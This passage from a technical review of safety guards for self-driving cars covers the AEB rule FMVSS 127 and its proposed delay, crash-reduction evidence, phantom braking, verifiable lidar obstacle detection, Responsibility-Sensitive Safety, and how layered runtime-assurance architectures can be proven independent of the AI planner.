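The two sides also disagree about what the track results show. No vehicle in NHTSA's 2020 research met all the requirements. In its tests of 2023 models, one vehicle could avoid contact at every speed and in every scenario with another car, though not on every run of the hardest test. NHTSA stressed that this vehicle cost less than the market average and that its makers had not designed it to meet the rule. The agency also cited tests by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers. The share of vehicles that avoided a stationary car in every run at 70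 km/h rose from 10% in the 2023 model year to 56% in the 2024 model year.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2025) asked a federal appeals court to review the rule on 17 January 2025. Three days later the incoming Trump administration froze new regulations, and NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2025) delayed the effective date of the November amendments. The court put the case on hold in February 2025 at the government's request. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the government told the court it was preparing to propose giving manufacturers two more years to comply.

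That proposal, issued on 24 November 2026, would move the deadline to 1 September 2031 for major manufacturers and to 2032 for small ones. It is a notice of proposed rulemaking, and the public has 60 days from its publication to comment, which runs into 2027. At the end of November 2026 the legal deadline was therefore still September 2029, and the lawsuit was still pending. The headline of NHTSA's press release, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, makes the change sound final, and some news reports described it that way. NHTSA (2025) also announced a delay of one model year for stricter AEB tests in its consumer rating programme.

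In 2024 NHTSA argued that rapid progress made the 2029 deadline achievable. In 2026 its administrator said that "the technology has not progressed as much as expected". In preliminary tests of 2025 models, the agency found that AEB still did not consistently avoid contact at high speed and in low light. The NHTSA press release gives no pass rates, so it is hard to judge how much of the reversal comes from new data and how much from the change of government.

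Perez (2026), in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, reports that the campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety calls the delay unnecessary. The group also finds it confusing, because the same government department is speeding up the deployment of self-driving cars, which also rely on automatic braking.

### How many crashes AEB prevents

The largest body of evidence from real roads comes from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which carmakers and NHTSA pool their data. Its study, released in January 2025, matched vehicle equipment to police-reported crashes and compared cars with and without AEB. It used crashes in which another vehicle hit the car from behind as a control, since AEB should make little difference to those. Cars with AEB had 46% fewer crashes into the vehicle ahead in model years 2015 to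 2017, and 52% fewer in model years 2021 to 2023. Pedestrian AEB reduced frontal crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles by only about 9%.

In 2022, Jessica Cicchino of the IIHS found that cars with automatic emergency braking had about a quarter fewer pedestrian crashes. She found no evidence of a benefit on unlit roads in the dark, on roads with speed limits of 50 mph or more, or when the car was turning. An average over all conditions can therefore hide conditions in which the guard does almost nothing. Those conditions matter most if a self-driving car's cameras also have trouble in the dark.

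In track tests, AEB performance falls quickly as speed rises. In 2022 the American Automobile Association (AAA) drove four popular models at a stationary dummy car, five times each per speed. AEB prevented the collision in 17 of 20 runs at 30 mph (48 km/h) but in only 6 of 20 at 40 mph (64 km/h). None of the cars avoided hitting a car crossing at a junction, or an oncoming car when turning left across its path. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the AAA's work for the same contrast. These cars predate the improvement that IIHS measured in 2024 models, so the figures for rear-end collisions are probably out of date. The junction results may be less outdated, because neither the voluntary commitment nor FMVSS 127 includes a junction test.

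Halving rear-end crashes is a large benefit from a feature already in most new cars, but it is a poor result for a guard. If each rear-end crash that would happen without AEB counts as a demand, AEB's probability of failure on demand is about one in two. This estimate is too harsh in one respect, because it counts a minor bump as a failure even if AEB removed most of the speed. It is still hundreds of times the one in 1,000 that Bloomfield and Rushby associate with even weak assurance.

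Passing FMVSS 127 would not by itself guarantee that automatic emergency braking (AEB) works reliably on the road. Testers would need about 3,000 successful runs in a row to show with 95% confidence that AEB fails less than once in every 1,000 times it is needed. Even then, the result would apply only to conditions like those on the test track.

### Phantom braking

When a car brakes hard for no visible reason, drivers call it phantom braking. It can cause a rear-end collision. It also makes drivers distrust the system, which is one reason some want an off switch.

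False stops are hard to eliminate because real emergencies are so rare compared with harmless objects. Suppose a car passes 300,000 signs, bridges, parked cars and pedestrians in a year, and AEB mistakes one in a million of them for an imminent collision. Each driver would experience a false stop only about once in three years, but a million such cars would produce more than 800 a day.

Two false-activation tests cannot show whether a system comes near such a rate. Land Line's *NHTSA* recounts that truck drivers have reported false activations from the shadow of an overpass and from guardrails on a bend. The track tests for cars exclude overhead structures and bends.

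NHTSA has been investigating false braking in certain Freightliner trucks since May 2023. It had 18 complaints of braking with no obstacle on the road, and in some cases the truck stopped completely in its lane. Land Line's *The case for pumping the brakes on truck mandates* adds the case of a truck that jackknifed on a snowy motorway in Michigan after a false activation. Land Line writes for truckers, whose main association opposes the AEB mandate for trucks. The complaints show that false stops happen and can be dangerous, but we can't calculate a rate without the number of miles driven. They are also weak evidence about cars, which have different loads, brakes and sensors.

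Carmakers warn that FMVSS 127 as written will make cars brake unpredictably. The stopping calculation somewhat supports this warning. To stop for a stationary car from 80 km/h, AEB must start braking at least 1.7 seconds before impact, but an attentive driver could still steer clear for another 0.8 seconds or so. Some drivers will therefore be about to steer around the obstacle when AEB brakes. In its November 2026 proposal, the regulator asks for data on false braking and on the dangers of unexpected braking, so it evidently considers the question open.

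### Is braking enough to guard a self-driving car?

Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that a simple braking system can provide full assurance, although it is appealing as a guard because it is easy to assure. Their first reason is that a car can crash in many ways. They cite a paper by Mehmed and colleagues, which draws on an NHTSA study that sorts 5.9 million crashes involving human drivers into 37 categories. Only a few of these categories involve running into the vehicle ahead. The others include skids, drifting off the road and turning across oncoming traffic.

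Counting categories somewhat exaggerates the gap, because rear-end crashes are among the most common. But human crashes may be a poor guide to how a self-driving car will fail. People follow too closely because they are distracted or impatient. Software need not have these faults, but it may keep driving towards an overturned lorry that any person would recognise.

Bloomfield and Rushby also give the opposing argument that, however many causes a collision might have, a car can only brake or swerve in the last second. A guard therefore doesn't need to determine why the car is about to hit something. A small set of such guards might be enough, provided that engineers can show the guards will always select and carry out the right response.

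This argument holds for the response, but detection is less simple at a junction. Suppose two cars approach a crossing at right angles, each at 50 km/h, and will reach the same point at the same moment. To stop short of that point, the guarded car must begin to brake when it is about 16 m away. The other car is then also 16 m from the point, so it is 45 degrees to the side, where a sensor aimed at the lane ahead may not detect it. The other driver can also still stop. A guard that brakes for every car in this position will brake for many drivers who were about to give way, but if it waits, it will sometimes be too late. To do better, it has to predict what the other driver will do, which requires the kind of perception that the simple guard was meant to avoid.

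Even when detection is perfect, braking doesn't always prevent a crash. Braking can't prevent a head-on collision with a car that keeps coming, though it makes the impact less severe. It does little on ice, and it may make things worse if a lorry is close behind. Swerving helps in some of these cases, but the guard must first check that the space beside the car is empty.

A braking guard can support a conditional guarantee. If it detects every obstacle at 38 m and the tyres can deliver 8 m/s², a car travelling at up to 80 km/h will not hit a stationary object that was already in its path at that distance. If the road allows only 4 m/s², the limit falls to about 59 km/h. A self-driving car's software can respect such a limit at all times, whereas AEB in an ordinary car has to cope with whatever speed the driver has chosen, so the success rates of AEB with human drivers may understate what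 a purpose-built guard could do. Detecting every obstacle is the difficult condition to meet, although researchers have proved bounds on lidar detection for some simple cases.

Even a guard that meets these conditions affects how the car drives. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that the primary system may have to avoid a manoeuvre it has correctly judged safe, such as pulling into a modest gap behind a slower car, because the guard would react with an emergency stop. The primary system must therefore predict the guard's behaviour as well as the traffic's, or the car will brake so often that its operators are tempted to disable the guard. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while driving itself. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking.

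Some hazards are outside the guard's task. Bloomfield and Rushby mention dozens of reports of robotaxis getting in the way of emergency crews in San Francisco. A braking guard would not intervene when a robotaxi stops in front of a fire engine and stays there, because the robotaxi is not about to hit anything.

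## Can a guard detect obstacles without machine learning?

A braking guard can guarantee a stop only if it detects every obstacle early enough, and nobody can show that a trained network does this. A guard that only brakes has an easier task than the primary system, because it has to detect an object ahead of the car but not identify it.

Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Verifiable Obstacle Detection*, work out that such a guard needs only the distance to the nearest point of each obstacle, and a line across the road there that the car must not cross. The car avoids obstacles by staying out of the space they occupy, so the guard doesn't have to classify them as buses or hedges. The primary system still needs those labels to help it predict movement and plan smooth manoeuvres.

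The guard needs a firm limit on how much it overestimates the distance to an obstacle, because the car may not stop in time if the obstacle is closer than estimated. Underestimating the distance only makes the car brake early. Bansal and colleagues also let the guard ignore anything completely hidden behind a detected obstacle, since a car that stops before the nearer object can't hit the hidden one. This is sound for a wall behind a parked van, but their guarantee doesn't cover a child who steps out from behind the van.

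### Telling an obstacle from the road

A roof-mounted lidar typically spins a vertical stack of lasers. The main example uses recordings published by the robotaxi company Waymo, from a lidar with 64 beams that sits 2.18 m above the ground. The beams fan out from 2.4 degrees above the horizontal to 17.6 degrees below it. At each step of the rotation, the lidar measures a column of up to 64 distances.

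The depth clustering algorithm works up each column of points from the bottom. It assumes the lowest point is on the road, then calculates the slope of the line from each point to the next one up. On a level road, the slope stays near zero. Where the slope changes by more than a threshold, set at 10 degrees in tests, the algorithm marks the upper point and everything above it in the column as part of an obstacle. It then groups neighbouring obstacle points into objects. The algorithm needs no training, and an engineer can check its geometry on paper.

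Suppose an obstacle with a vertical face stands on level ground. A beam that points down at an angle ξ from a lidar at height H is at height H − x tan ξ after a horizontal distance x, and it strikes an obstacle there if the obstacle is at least that tall. If two beams strike the face, the slope between the two points is 90 degrees. The slope therefore rises from 0 to 90 degrees in two steps, so at least one step is 45 degrees or more, far above the threshold. If only one beam strikes the face, the algorithm detects the obstacle only when the line from the last point on the road to the point on the face is steep enough.

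Beams spread apart as they travel. With a third of a degree between them, two neighbouring beams are 12 cm apart vertically at 20 m and 41 cm apart at 70 m, so a low, distant obstacle may catch one beam or none. The height at which detection becomes certain therefore rises with distance, in small jumps. Bansal and colleagues draw a straight line that never falls below this jagged curve. An obstacle of height y at distance x is certain to be detected if

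y ≥ kx + b

where k and b depend on the lidar and the algorithm's settings. They extend the argument to leaning obstacles, to obstacles with a gap underneath (such as a car), to changes in the road's gradient and to small errors in the measured distances. For the Waymo lidar, the jagged curve stays below half a metre out to the sensor's full range of 75 m in all the cases they plot.

They then tried the algorithm on 16 clear-weather scenes, picked at random from 202 in the Waymo data. Of 98,224 labelled vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists and unknown objects, 7,565 were outside the lidar's blind zone close to the car and posed a risk of collision. An automatic comparison matched 7,402 of these and left 163 possible misses. The team checked these by hand and concluded that none was a real miss. In 153 cases the label was larger than the object or out of place, and in the other ten the algorithm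 had split a vehicle into more than one piece.

No misses is a good result, but the people who proposed the method also reviewed the doubtful cases. The total counts sightings rather than separate objects. For example, all ten split detections were of one vehicle in consecutive frames. The proof covers only the step that separates obstacles from the road. The full algorithm then filters out noise and draws boundaries around objects, and Bansal and colleagues have not proved that these later steps never discard a real obstacle.

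### A speed limit from geometry

Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Perception Simplex*, turn the detection rule into a speed limit. A regulator would first have to set h, the height of the lowest obstacle that the car must avoid. Solving the rule for x shows that detection is certain within a distance of (h − b)/k. The usable range is either this distance or the lidar's own range in the current weather, whichever is shorter. Subtracting a safety margin leaves D, the distance in which the car must be able to stop. Setting the stopping distance vτ + v²/(2a) equal to D, where τ is the delay and a the braking rate, gives the highest safe speed:

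v = √((aτ)² + 2aD) − aτ

In the worked example, h is 0.75 m, taken as the height of the back of a saloon car. The car brakes at 7.5 m/s² after a delay of 0.01 seconds, and the margin is 0.1 m. The resulting speed limit is 17.71 m/s, or 64 km/h. This implies that D is about 21 m, although the simulated lidar has a range of 100 m. The lidar has only 32 beams, on average more than a degree apart, so at 21 m the gap between neighbouring beams is already about half a metre.

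A finer lidar would raise the limit. The Waymo lidar should detect a 0.75 m obstacle anywhere within 75 m, and the same formula allows 33 m/s, or 120 km/h, at that range. Lower obstacles reduce the limit. If the guard is certain to detect an object only within 10 m, the car must stay below about 44 km/h.

The delay of 0.01 seconds is too optimistic. In the team's measurements, the guard's two computing steps together took up to 0.048 seconds, not counting the wait for the next lidar sweep or the time the brakes need to act. With a total delay of 0.3 seconds, the limit in the worked example falls from 64 to 56 km/h. If the road also limits braking to 4 m/s², it falls to 43 km/h.

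### Perception Simplex

Perception Simplex is also the name of the team's guard. It runs depth clustering alongside a complete driving program that uses learned perception, in this case Apollo 5.0, open-source software from the Chinese company Baidu. For each obstacle the guard detects, it checks whether Apollo has detected something there too. The guard acts only if Apollo hasn't. It then calculates whether the obstacle could be in the car's path before the car can stop, given the obstacle's speed and maximum acceleration, and brakes if it could. The design also keeps the car below the safe speed.

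This arrangement would help with the empty cardboard box that a plain braking guard stops for, because Perception Simplex doesn't interfere if the primary system has detected the box and plans to drive over it. But the guard checks only whether the primary system has detected an obstacle, not what the car does about it. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a deer that jumps into the road. If Apollo fails to detect the deer, the guard brakes, but once Apollo detects it, the guard releases the brakes, even if the car then hits the deer. Hitting the deer may be better than swerving into another car, but the guard can't assess whether it is.

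They focus on missed obstacles because of past fatal crashes. They found public investigation reports on four fatal crashes involving automated driving, and in each one the system had failed to detect an obstacle or had disregarded it.

To test the guard, they simulated a car approaching a stationary vehicle from ten distances between 10 and 100 m, at eight speeds between 5 and 40 m/s. They ran each combination ten times in each of three configurations, 2,400 runs in all:

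- Apollo drove without the guard.
- The car braked fully from the first moment, which is the best that any braking guard could do.
- The guard was active, but the team deleted the obstacle from Apollo's output before it reached the guard.

Below the 17.71 m/s limit, the guard did as well as immediate full braking. It could not prevent every crash, because the car sometimes started too close to the vehicle ahead. For example, a car at 15 m/s needs 15 m to stop, so it will hit a vehicle 10 m ahead whatever the guard does. Above the limit, the guard had more collisions than immediate braking, though it still stopped the car in time in some runs. Only three of the eight speeds were below the limit, and every run used the same scenario. The experiment therefore confirms that the program behaves as the theorem predicts in a simple case, but it can't show how often the theorem's assumptions hold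 on real roads.

The guard's obstacle detection took 7 milliseconds on average, compared with 69 for the corresponding stage in Apollo. Unnecessary stops are a bigger problem than computing time. In simulations for *Synergistic Simplex*, the learned driver missed an obstacle in the next lane that was close to the car's own lane but not blocking it. The car completed all ten runs without a guard but only one with Perception Simplex, because the guard had no lane information and braked for an obstacle the car would have passed. Giving the guard learned lane information raised the number of completed runs to seven.

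### Conditions on the guarantee

The theorem assumes that the lidar works and that every beam returns from the first solid thing it meets. Fog, rain, smoke and dust can break that assumption. As a rule of thumb, Bansal and colleagues estimate that a lidar's range falls to a tenth in haze and a hundredth in dense fog. In the worked example, haze would cut the range from 100 m to 10 m and the speed limit to about 44 km/h, while dense fog would cut them to 1 m and about 13 km/h. To apply the right limit, the guard needs a current measurement of its detection range, which Bansal and colleagues leave to other methods.

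The proof does not cover some objects, even in clear air. Glass, mirrors and very dark surfaces may return no usable signal. At 75 m, the Waymo lidar can miss an object narrower than 17 cm, because it may fit between two steps of the lidar's rotation. The algorithm classifies a surface that slopes up at less than 10 degrees as road, and it cannot detect a hole, which has no height. The roof lidar also has a blind zone of 6.7 m around the car, and covering it requires extra sensors lower down.

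The most restrictive assumption is that the obstacle is stationary or moving away. This suits a motorway with a central barrier, where hazards ahead are mostly stopped or travelling in the same direction. It doesn't cover cars approaching from the side at a junction, which were already the hardest case for a braking guard.

The guard can only respond by stopping the car. That can prevent a collision with whatever is ahead, but it can leave the car stationary in a fast lane.

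### Laser scanners on factory floors

Factories have long used guards that detect objects without identifying them. A safety laser scanner on a driverless truck typically sweeps a beam across a single horizontal plane near the floor. The installer programs a protective zone in front of the truck, and the truck stops if anything enters it, whether a leg or a pallet. Many scanners also have an outer zone, where an object only makes the truck slow down.

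Manufacturers can have these devices certified under machinery-safety standards. A common rating corresponds to less than one dangerous failure in a million hours. That rating covers faults inside the scanner, but not a poor choice of zone or a load that sticks out above the beam.

A scanner can use an even simpler detection method than depth clustering because the factory floor removes most of the difficulties. A truck that travels at 1.5 m/s, reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 1 m/s² stops in 1.4 m, while a car braking hard from 80 km/h needs about 38 m. The short stopping distance also makes a level beam practical. If the ground ahead rises by one degree, a beam 15 cm above it hits the surface after about 8.6 m. This doesn't affect the truck, which only needs to check the first 1.4 m, but a car that relied on the same beam would brake for gentle hills.

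The factory's owner can also keep the floor flat and clean, limit the trucks' speed, train the staff and keep other people out. No carmaker has this much control over public roads. A false stop in the factory reduces production somewhat, but there is usually nothing close behind the truck at high speed.

### Several narrow guards instead of one broad one

Designers can still divide the road into narrower conditions and build a guard for each. Such a slice of the operational design domain is a micro-ODD. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, proposed the idea after examining Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a model for proving that a self-driving car's manoeuvres are safe. One of its rules sets the distance a car must keep from the vehicle in front in case that vehicle brakes suddenly. If both travel at speed v, and the follower doesn't accelerate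 while it reacts, the rule is

d = vτ + v²/(2a_f) − v²/(2a_l)

where τ is the follower's delay, a_f is the braking it can be sure of and a_l is the hardest the leader might brake.

A car that can brake at 7 m/s² needs a gap of 26 m at 90 km/h if its response is delayed by half a second and the car ahead can brake at 10 m/s². On ice, where it may manage only 1.5 m/s² and the car ahead may have better tyres, it needs 190 m. Always allowing for ice would make a car safe from this hazard, but few people would want to use it, and always assuming a dry road would be unsafe in winter.

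With micro-ODDs, the car applies the 26 m rule on dry roads and the 190 m rule on ice. The designers prove safety for every condition each micro-ODD allows, so the only uncertainty left is whether the car has chosen the micro-ODD that matches the real road. Koopman and colleagues argue that putting probabilities for the road surface into the formula instead would lose much of the benefit of a proof.

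Even a simple guard needs careful checking in the conditions it was designed for. Koopman and colleagues found an error in the original following rule, which compares only the two cars' stopping points. Suppose both cars travel at 90 km/h, but the follower can brake at 10 m/s² and the leader at only 5 m/s². The formula gives a negative distance, so it requires no gap. But the follower gets 1.25 m closer to the leader during its half-second delay and its first half-second of braking. If the gap is smaller than that, the follower hits the leader, even though its calculated stopping point is further back. They corrected the rule by requiring the follower to stay behind the leader throughout the braking.

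Bloomfield and Rushby extend the idea to a set of backup guards. They think engineers could strongly assure automatic emergency braking for a micro-ODD such as forward collisions on highways below 80 mph (129 km/h). Another guard could cover forward collisions in city traffic. Keeping every guard active all the time might cause too many false alarms, so a selector would turn on the ones that suit the current conditions or turn off those that don't.

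### Who checks the selector?

Bloomfield and Rushby expect that the selector will itself need machine learning. If it picks the dry-road guard on ice, the guard's safety proof is still correct but doesn't cover those conditions. Suppose each guard fails on one demand in 100,000 when used in the right conditions, but the selector picks the wrong guard on one demand in 1,000, and a wrong choice always leads to failure. The selector and guards together then fail on about one demand in 1,000, and improving the guards would make almost no difference.

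Bloomfield and Rushby reply that selection is a simple enough function that methods that assure AI directly may be adequate. They cite *Learning Monitor Ensembles for Operational Design Domains* (2023) by Torfah and colleagues, which is about groups of learned monitors. If three monitors vote, and each is wrong one time in 100 independently of the others, the majority is wrong about three times in 10,000. But monitors that learned from similar examples are unlikely to be this independent.

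Selection may be easier than perception. The type of road usually stays the same for minutes at a time, so the selector can gather evidence before it switches. It also chooses continuously, so ordinary driving tests it far more often than it tests emergency braking. Some choices may need no machine learning. A map and a satellite position can distinguish a motorway from a city street, much as a geofence does, and a thermometer can at least rule out ice on a hot day.

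But a low average error rate is not enough, because the selector has to be right when the guard is needed. Low sun on a wet road could cause glare in both the selector's camera and the primary system's. The selector would then be most likely to choose wrongly when the primary system is most likely to need the guard. Keeping the selector separate from the perception it helps check is a partial remedy. *Synergistic Simplex* includes a proof that a guard can use learned information safely if that information is correct and neither depends on the learned detector being guarded nor feeds into it. This separation prevents an error in one network from spreading to the other, but the same glare can still make both fail.

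Conditions can also change too quickly for any selector to choose the right guard in time. Koopman and colleagues single out changes during hard braking as especially difficult. Suppose a car starts to brake from 80 km/h at 8 m/s² and reaches a patch of ice after 15 m. It is still travelling at 57 km/h, and at 1.5 m/s² it needs another 85 m to stop. It therefore brakes for 100 m in all instead of 31 m, even if the selector correctly switches to the icy-road guard as soon as the car reaches the ice.

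The selector can reduce these risks by choosing the most cautious guard unless it has good evidence that a less cautious one is safe. But on a cold, damp morning, a car that couldn't rule out ice would stay 190 m behind the car in front, and other drivers would keep moving into the gap.

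## How can AI layers and guards be arranged?

A geofence, a braking system and a lidar guard can each serve as a backup guard, because each senses danger in its own way. The designer must also decide which layers go in front of the backup guard, and which of them may share a model of the surroundings. Bloomfield and Rushby compare eight arrangements. In all eight, AI perception builds a local model of the surroundings and an AI action subsystem uses that model to drive. They differ in which guards they add and where those guards get their information.

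| No. | Arrangement | What the guards rely on | What the designer may claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI alone | No guard | No assurance |
| 2 | AI with a backup guard | The guard's own conventional sensing | Assured for the hazards the guard covers |
| 3 | AI with an action guard | The primary system's local model | No assurance |
| 4 | AI with an action guard and a backup guard | Action guard: the primary system's model. Backup guard: its own sensing | Assured by the backup guard, which should have to act less often |
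| 5 | AI with an action guard that has separate, diverse perception | A second AI-built model | No assurance |
| 6 | Diverse perception systems feeding one model, with an action guard | The combined model | Weakly assured |
| 7 | As 6, with a backup guard | Action guard: the combined model. Backup guard: its own sensing | Assured by the backup guard, behind weakly assured layers |
| 8 | As 7, with several backup guards and a selector | As 7, plus the selector's reading of the conditions | Assured if the selector is assured too |

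A car driven by AI alone may drive well, but Bloomfield and Rushby hold that no assured claim can be made about it. Adding a backup guard makes such a claim possible. The guard doesn't use the AI's local model and can override commands on their way to the brakes and steering, so its protection doesn't depend on how good the AI is. A guard like this is enough for a drone inside a geofence, but for a car, Bloomfield and Rushby want a careful argument that the guard covers enough hazards and that people will accept its interventions.

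An action guard that uses the shared model inherits that model's mistakes, so it doesn't make the system assurable by itself. Adding a backup guard makes the system assurable, and that assurance depends only on the backup guard. The action guard then serves to stop bad plans early, so that the backup guard brakes less often.

Designers can also give the action guard its own model, built by a second perception system with a different design from the first. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that the designer can then claim no more than with a shared model, unless something compares the two models. They are right about the claim, but the car should still be safer, because the guard can block a dangerous plan if the first system misses a pedestrian and the second doesn't. The guard's model can also be simpler, containing unlabelled objects with a cautious margin around each. The drawback is that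 the guard blocks a good plan whenever its own perception system detects something that isn't there.

Alternatively, both perception systems can contribute to one model that the planner and the action guard share. Bloomfield and Rushby prefer this because two models are hard to manage without false alarms. But it creates a new point of failure, because if the combining step discards a pedestrian whom only one system detected, neither the planner nor the guard will account for that person. To combine the systems in a more principled way, Bloomfield and Rushby propose having the model predict each sensor's next reading. Small prediction errors adjust the model, and a large one triggers a slower and more thorough interpretation of the scene.

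The two most elaborate designs put conventional backup guards behind the combined model. One has a single backup guard, while the other has several, each for its own micro-ODD, and a selector that picks the right one. The selector also passes the conditions it has recognised to the local model. This doesn't weaken the backup guards, because information flows only from the assured part to the unassured part.

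Bloomfield and Rushby consider architectures 4, 7 and 8 the most attractive, with 8 ranked highest and 4 lowest of the three. All three rely on a conventional backup guard for the strong claim. The diagrams of architectures 6, 7 and 8 describe the combined model and the action guard as "weakly assured". The conclusion uses the term "moderately assured", which does not appear in any of the eight diagrams or in a footnote's scale that runs from "somewhat" through "weakly" to "strongly" assured.

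### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

An action guard needs a precise rule for what counts as dangerous. The best-known set of such rules for cars is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), published by the driver-assistance company Mobileye. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) notes that no car can guarantee it will never be in an accident. For example, a car with traffic on all sides can't stop the others from hitting it. RSS therefore aims for a car that never causes an accident and compensates for other drivers' reasonable mistakes.

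The rules formalise five common-sense principles: a driver should not hit the car in front, not cut in recklessly, not insist on the right of way, take care where visibility is poor, and avoid an accident whenever possible without causing another.

The rule for following another car gives a minimum distance. The version used above for dry and icy roads assumed that the follower doesn't accelerate while it reacts. The full rule allows for this:

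d = v_f τ + ½ a_acc τ² + (v_f + a_acc τ)² / (2a_f) − v_l² / (2a_l)

If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero. The terms are:

- v_f and v_l are the speeds of the follower and the leader.
- τ is the follower's response time.
- a_acc is the hardest the follower might accelerate during that time.
- a_f is the least braking the follower will apply afterwards.
- a_l is the hardest the leader might brake.

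Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The follower takes 0.5 seconds to respond, during which it might accelerate at 2 m/s², and then brakes at 4 m/s² or more. The leader might brake at up to 8 m/s². In the worst case, the follower covers 10.25 m and reaches 21 m/s before it starts braking, then needs another 55.1 m to stop, for a total of 65.4 m. The leader stops in 25 m, so the follower must keep a gap of about 40 m.

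When the gap falls below the minimum, RSS prescribes a "proper response". The follower may continue for the response time, accelerating no harder than a_acc, and must then brake at a_f or more until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. The proof is by induction. Each dangerous period starts from a safe gap, and the proper response ends the period without a collision, so no collision can occur as long as the assumptions hold. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) is a separate formal verification of these rules. It has theorems for cars driving in the same direction and for cars driving towards each other, and treats both as worst cases over the full response time.

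The 2017 proof assumes that the follower brakes less hard than the leader might. Koopman and colleagues found a counterexample in which the follower brakes harder, so the proof does not cover it.

When several cars are nearby, the guard separately calculates the acceleration limit that each one requires and applies the strictest. This keeps the calculation short, and the limits can't contradict each other.

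The guarantee also depends on the chosen numbers. If the leader in the example brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, it stops in 20 m, and a follower 40 m behind could hit it at about 23 km/h. A designer could assume that the leader might stop instantly, but the required gap would then be 65 m. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say this rule would prevent normal traffic flow, and they want regulators to set reasonable limits. The proof then shows that the car is safe as long as other drivers stay within those limits.

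RSS treats pedestrians in much the same way. If someone standing in a residential street might accelerate at 2 m/s² for half a second and then slow to a stop at the same rate, they can move half a metre. The car must always be able to respond without entering a circle of that radius around the person.

Bloomfield and Rushby mention two other action guards. Nvidia's Safety Force Field is also meant to keep a car from creating unsafe situations. REDriver checks a self-driving car's planned path against Chinese traffic laws.

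Any such guard detects only the faults that its rules describe. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) describes a simulated car with a faulty planner that skipped required checkpoints, entered forbidden zones or wasted its travel budget. Three guards that checked only driving safety, including one based on Simplex, detected none of these faults in 108 runs each. A guard that also checked the mission's rules had a detection rate of 59%, and the car completed 73% of its missions instead of 44%. The other guards' failure was almost guaranteed because they had no information about the mission, but it does show that a car can pass every collision check while driving somewhere it shouldn't.

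### A pedestrian missing from the model

To apply RSS to a pedestrian, the guard needs the person's position and speed to calculate a distance. If perception has missed the pedestrian, the guard will approve a plan to drive straight on. Bloomfield and Rushby make this criticism of RSS, the Safety Force Field and REDriver. All three check actions against the primary system's own local model, so only the backup guard can help after a missed detection.

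If a parked van blocks the view, RSS can require the car to allow for a pedestrian behind it, because the van is in the car's model of its surroundings. But when the network overlooks a pedestrian in plain sight, nothing in the model indicates that someone might be there.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues list missed objects among the possible sensing errors, along with ghost objects, wrong measurements and wrong meanings, such as misreading the colour of a traffic light. They propose using at least two independent sensing subsystems that can detect any object. Their proof about following distances covers only the car's decisions, so protection against missed pedestrians depends on the subsystems rarely failing together.

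Engineers can also put guards on the perception itself. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) describe three kinds in a set of safety-case templates for Dstl, the British defence laboratory. An environment guard checks that conditions suit the network. For a drone that must not fly in poor light, this could be a simple photocell. A health guard checks for signs that the network is unreliable, for instance by testing whether a slight change to the input changes the output. A behaviour guard detects outputs outside the normal range. The templates exclude machine learning from all three guards because it could make them impossible to verify.

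These checks can reveal that perception is working poorly, but a network can also be wrong without any warning sign. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that a network may give the same answer to many similar inputs even when all of them are unlike anything in its training data. A test that alters the input slightly would then miss the error.

Zheng and colleagues argue that perception should accompany a label such as "pedestrian" with its uncertainty, the supporting evidence and the conditions in which the label is reliable, and that it should be able to report "unknown". An action guard could then slow the car when perception is uncertain about a patch of road, instead of treating the patch as empty. This helps only if the network's uncertainty is high when it is wrong.

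### When is a proof about the guard independent of the AI?

Part of the appeal of a guard is that engineers should be able to retrain or replace the AI without repeating the guard's safety proof. In *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, a draft paper with theorems but no experiments, Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) work out when this is true. They call anything that proposes actions, such as a learned planner, a "generator".

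A planner can get a dangerous proposal past a guard by trying repeatedly. Suppose the guard tests each proposal separately and wrongly accepts a dangerous one 5% of the time. If every proposal is dangerous and the guard's errors are independent, the probability that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, in ten tries and about 92% in 50. The planner doesn't have to be malicious, because generating many candidates and keeping one that passes the check is a normal way to run a learned planner.

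To prevent this, the guard can estimate the whole set of safe actions from its own information and accept only proposals in that set. A dangerous proposal can then be accepted only if the set contains a dangerous action, and retrying doesn't change the chance that it does. Wan and colleagues prove that a guard can limit the risk of accepting a dangerous proposal for every possible planner if and only if it limits this chance.

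For a whole journey to be safe, the planner must also have no route to the controls that bypasses the guard, and a separately certified fallback must take over when the planner proposes nothing from the safe set. Skipping the check whenever the planner reports high confidence would count as a bypass, because a bad planner could always report high confidence.

If the guard finds the safe set by a fixed calculation, the chance of a safety violation is at most

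Γ + η

where Γ is the chance that the true state of the surroundings ever falls outside the range the guard considers possible, and η is the risk left over in the design-time proof. The guard's own calculation adds nothing. An RSS guard that treats the local model as exact considers only one state possible, so for that guard Γ is the chance that the model is ever wrong.

Giving every quantity in the model its own error range doesn't solve this by itself. If a model has 13 quantities, each within its range 95% of the time, and their errors are independent, all 13 are within range only 51% of the time.

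A proof about an action guard doesn't have to depend on the AI that plans, but it does depend on the AI that perceives. With a shared local model, engineers can replace the planner and keep the proof, but they need new evidence about Γ if they retrain the perception network. They also need new evidence if they retrain a single network that both perceives and plans.

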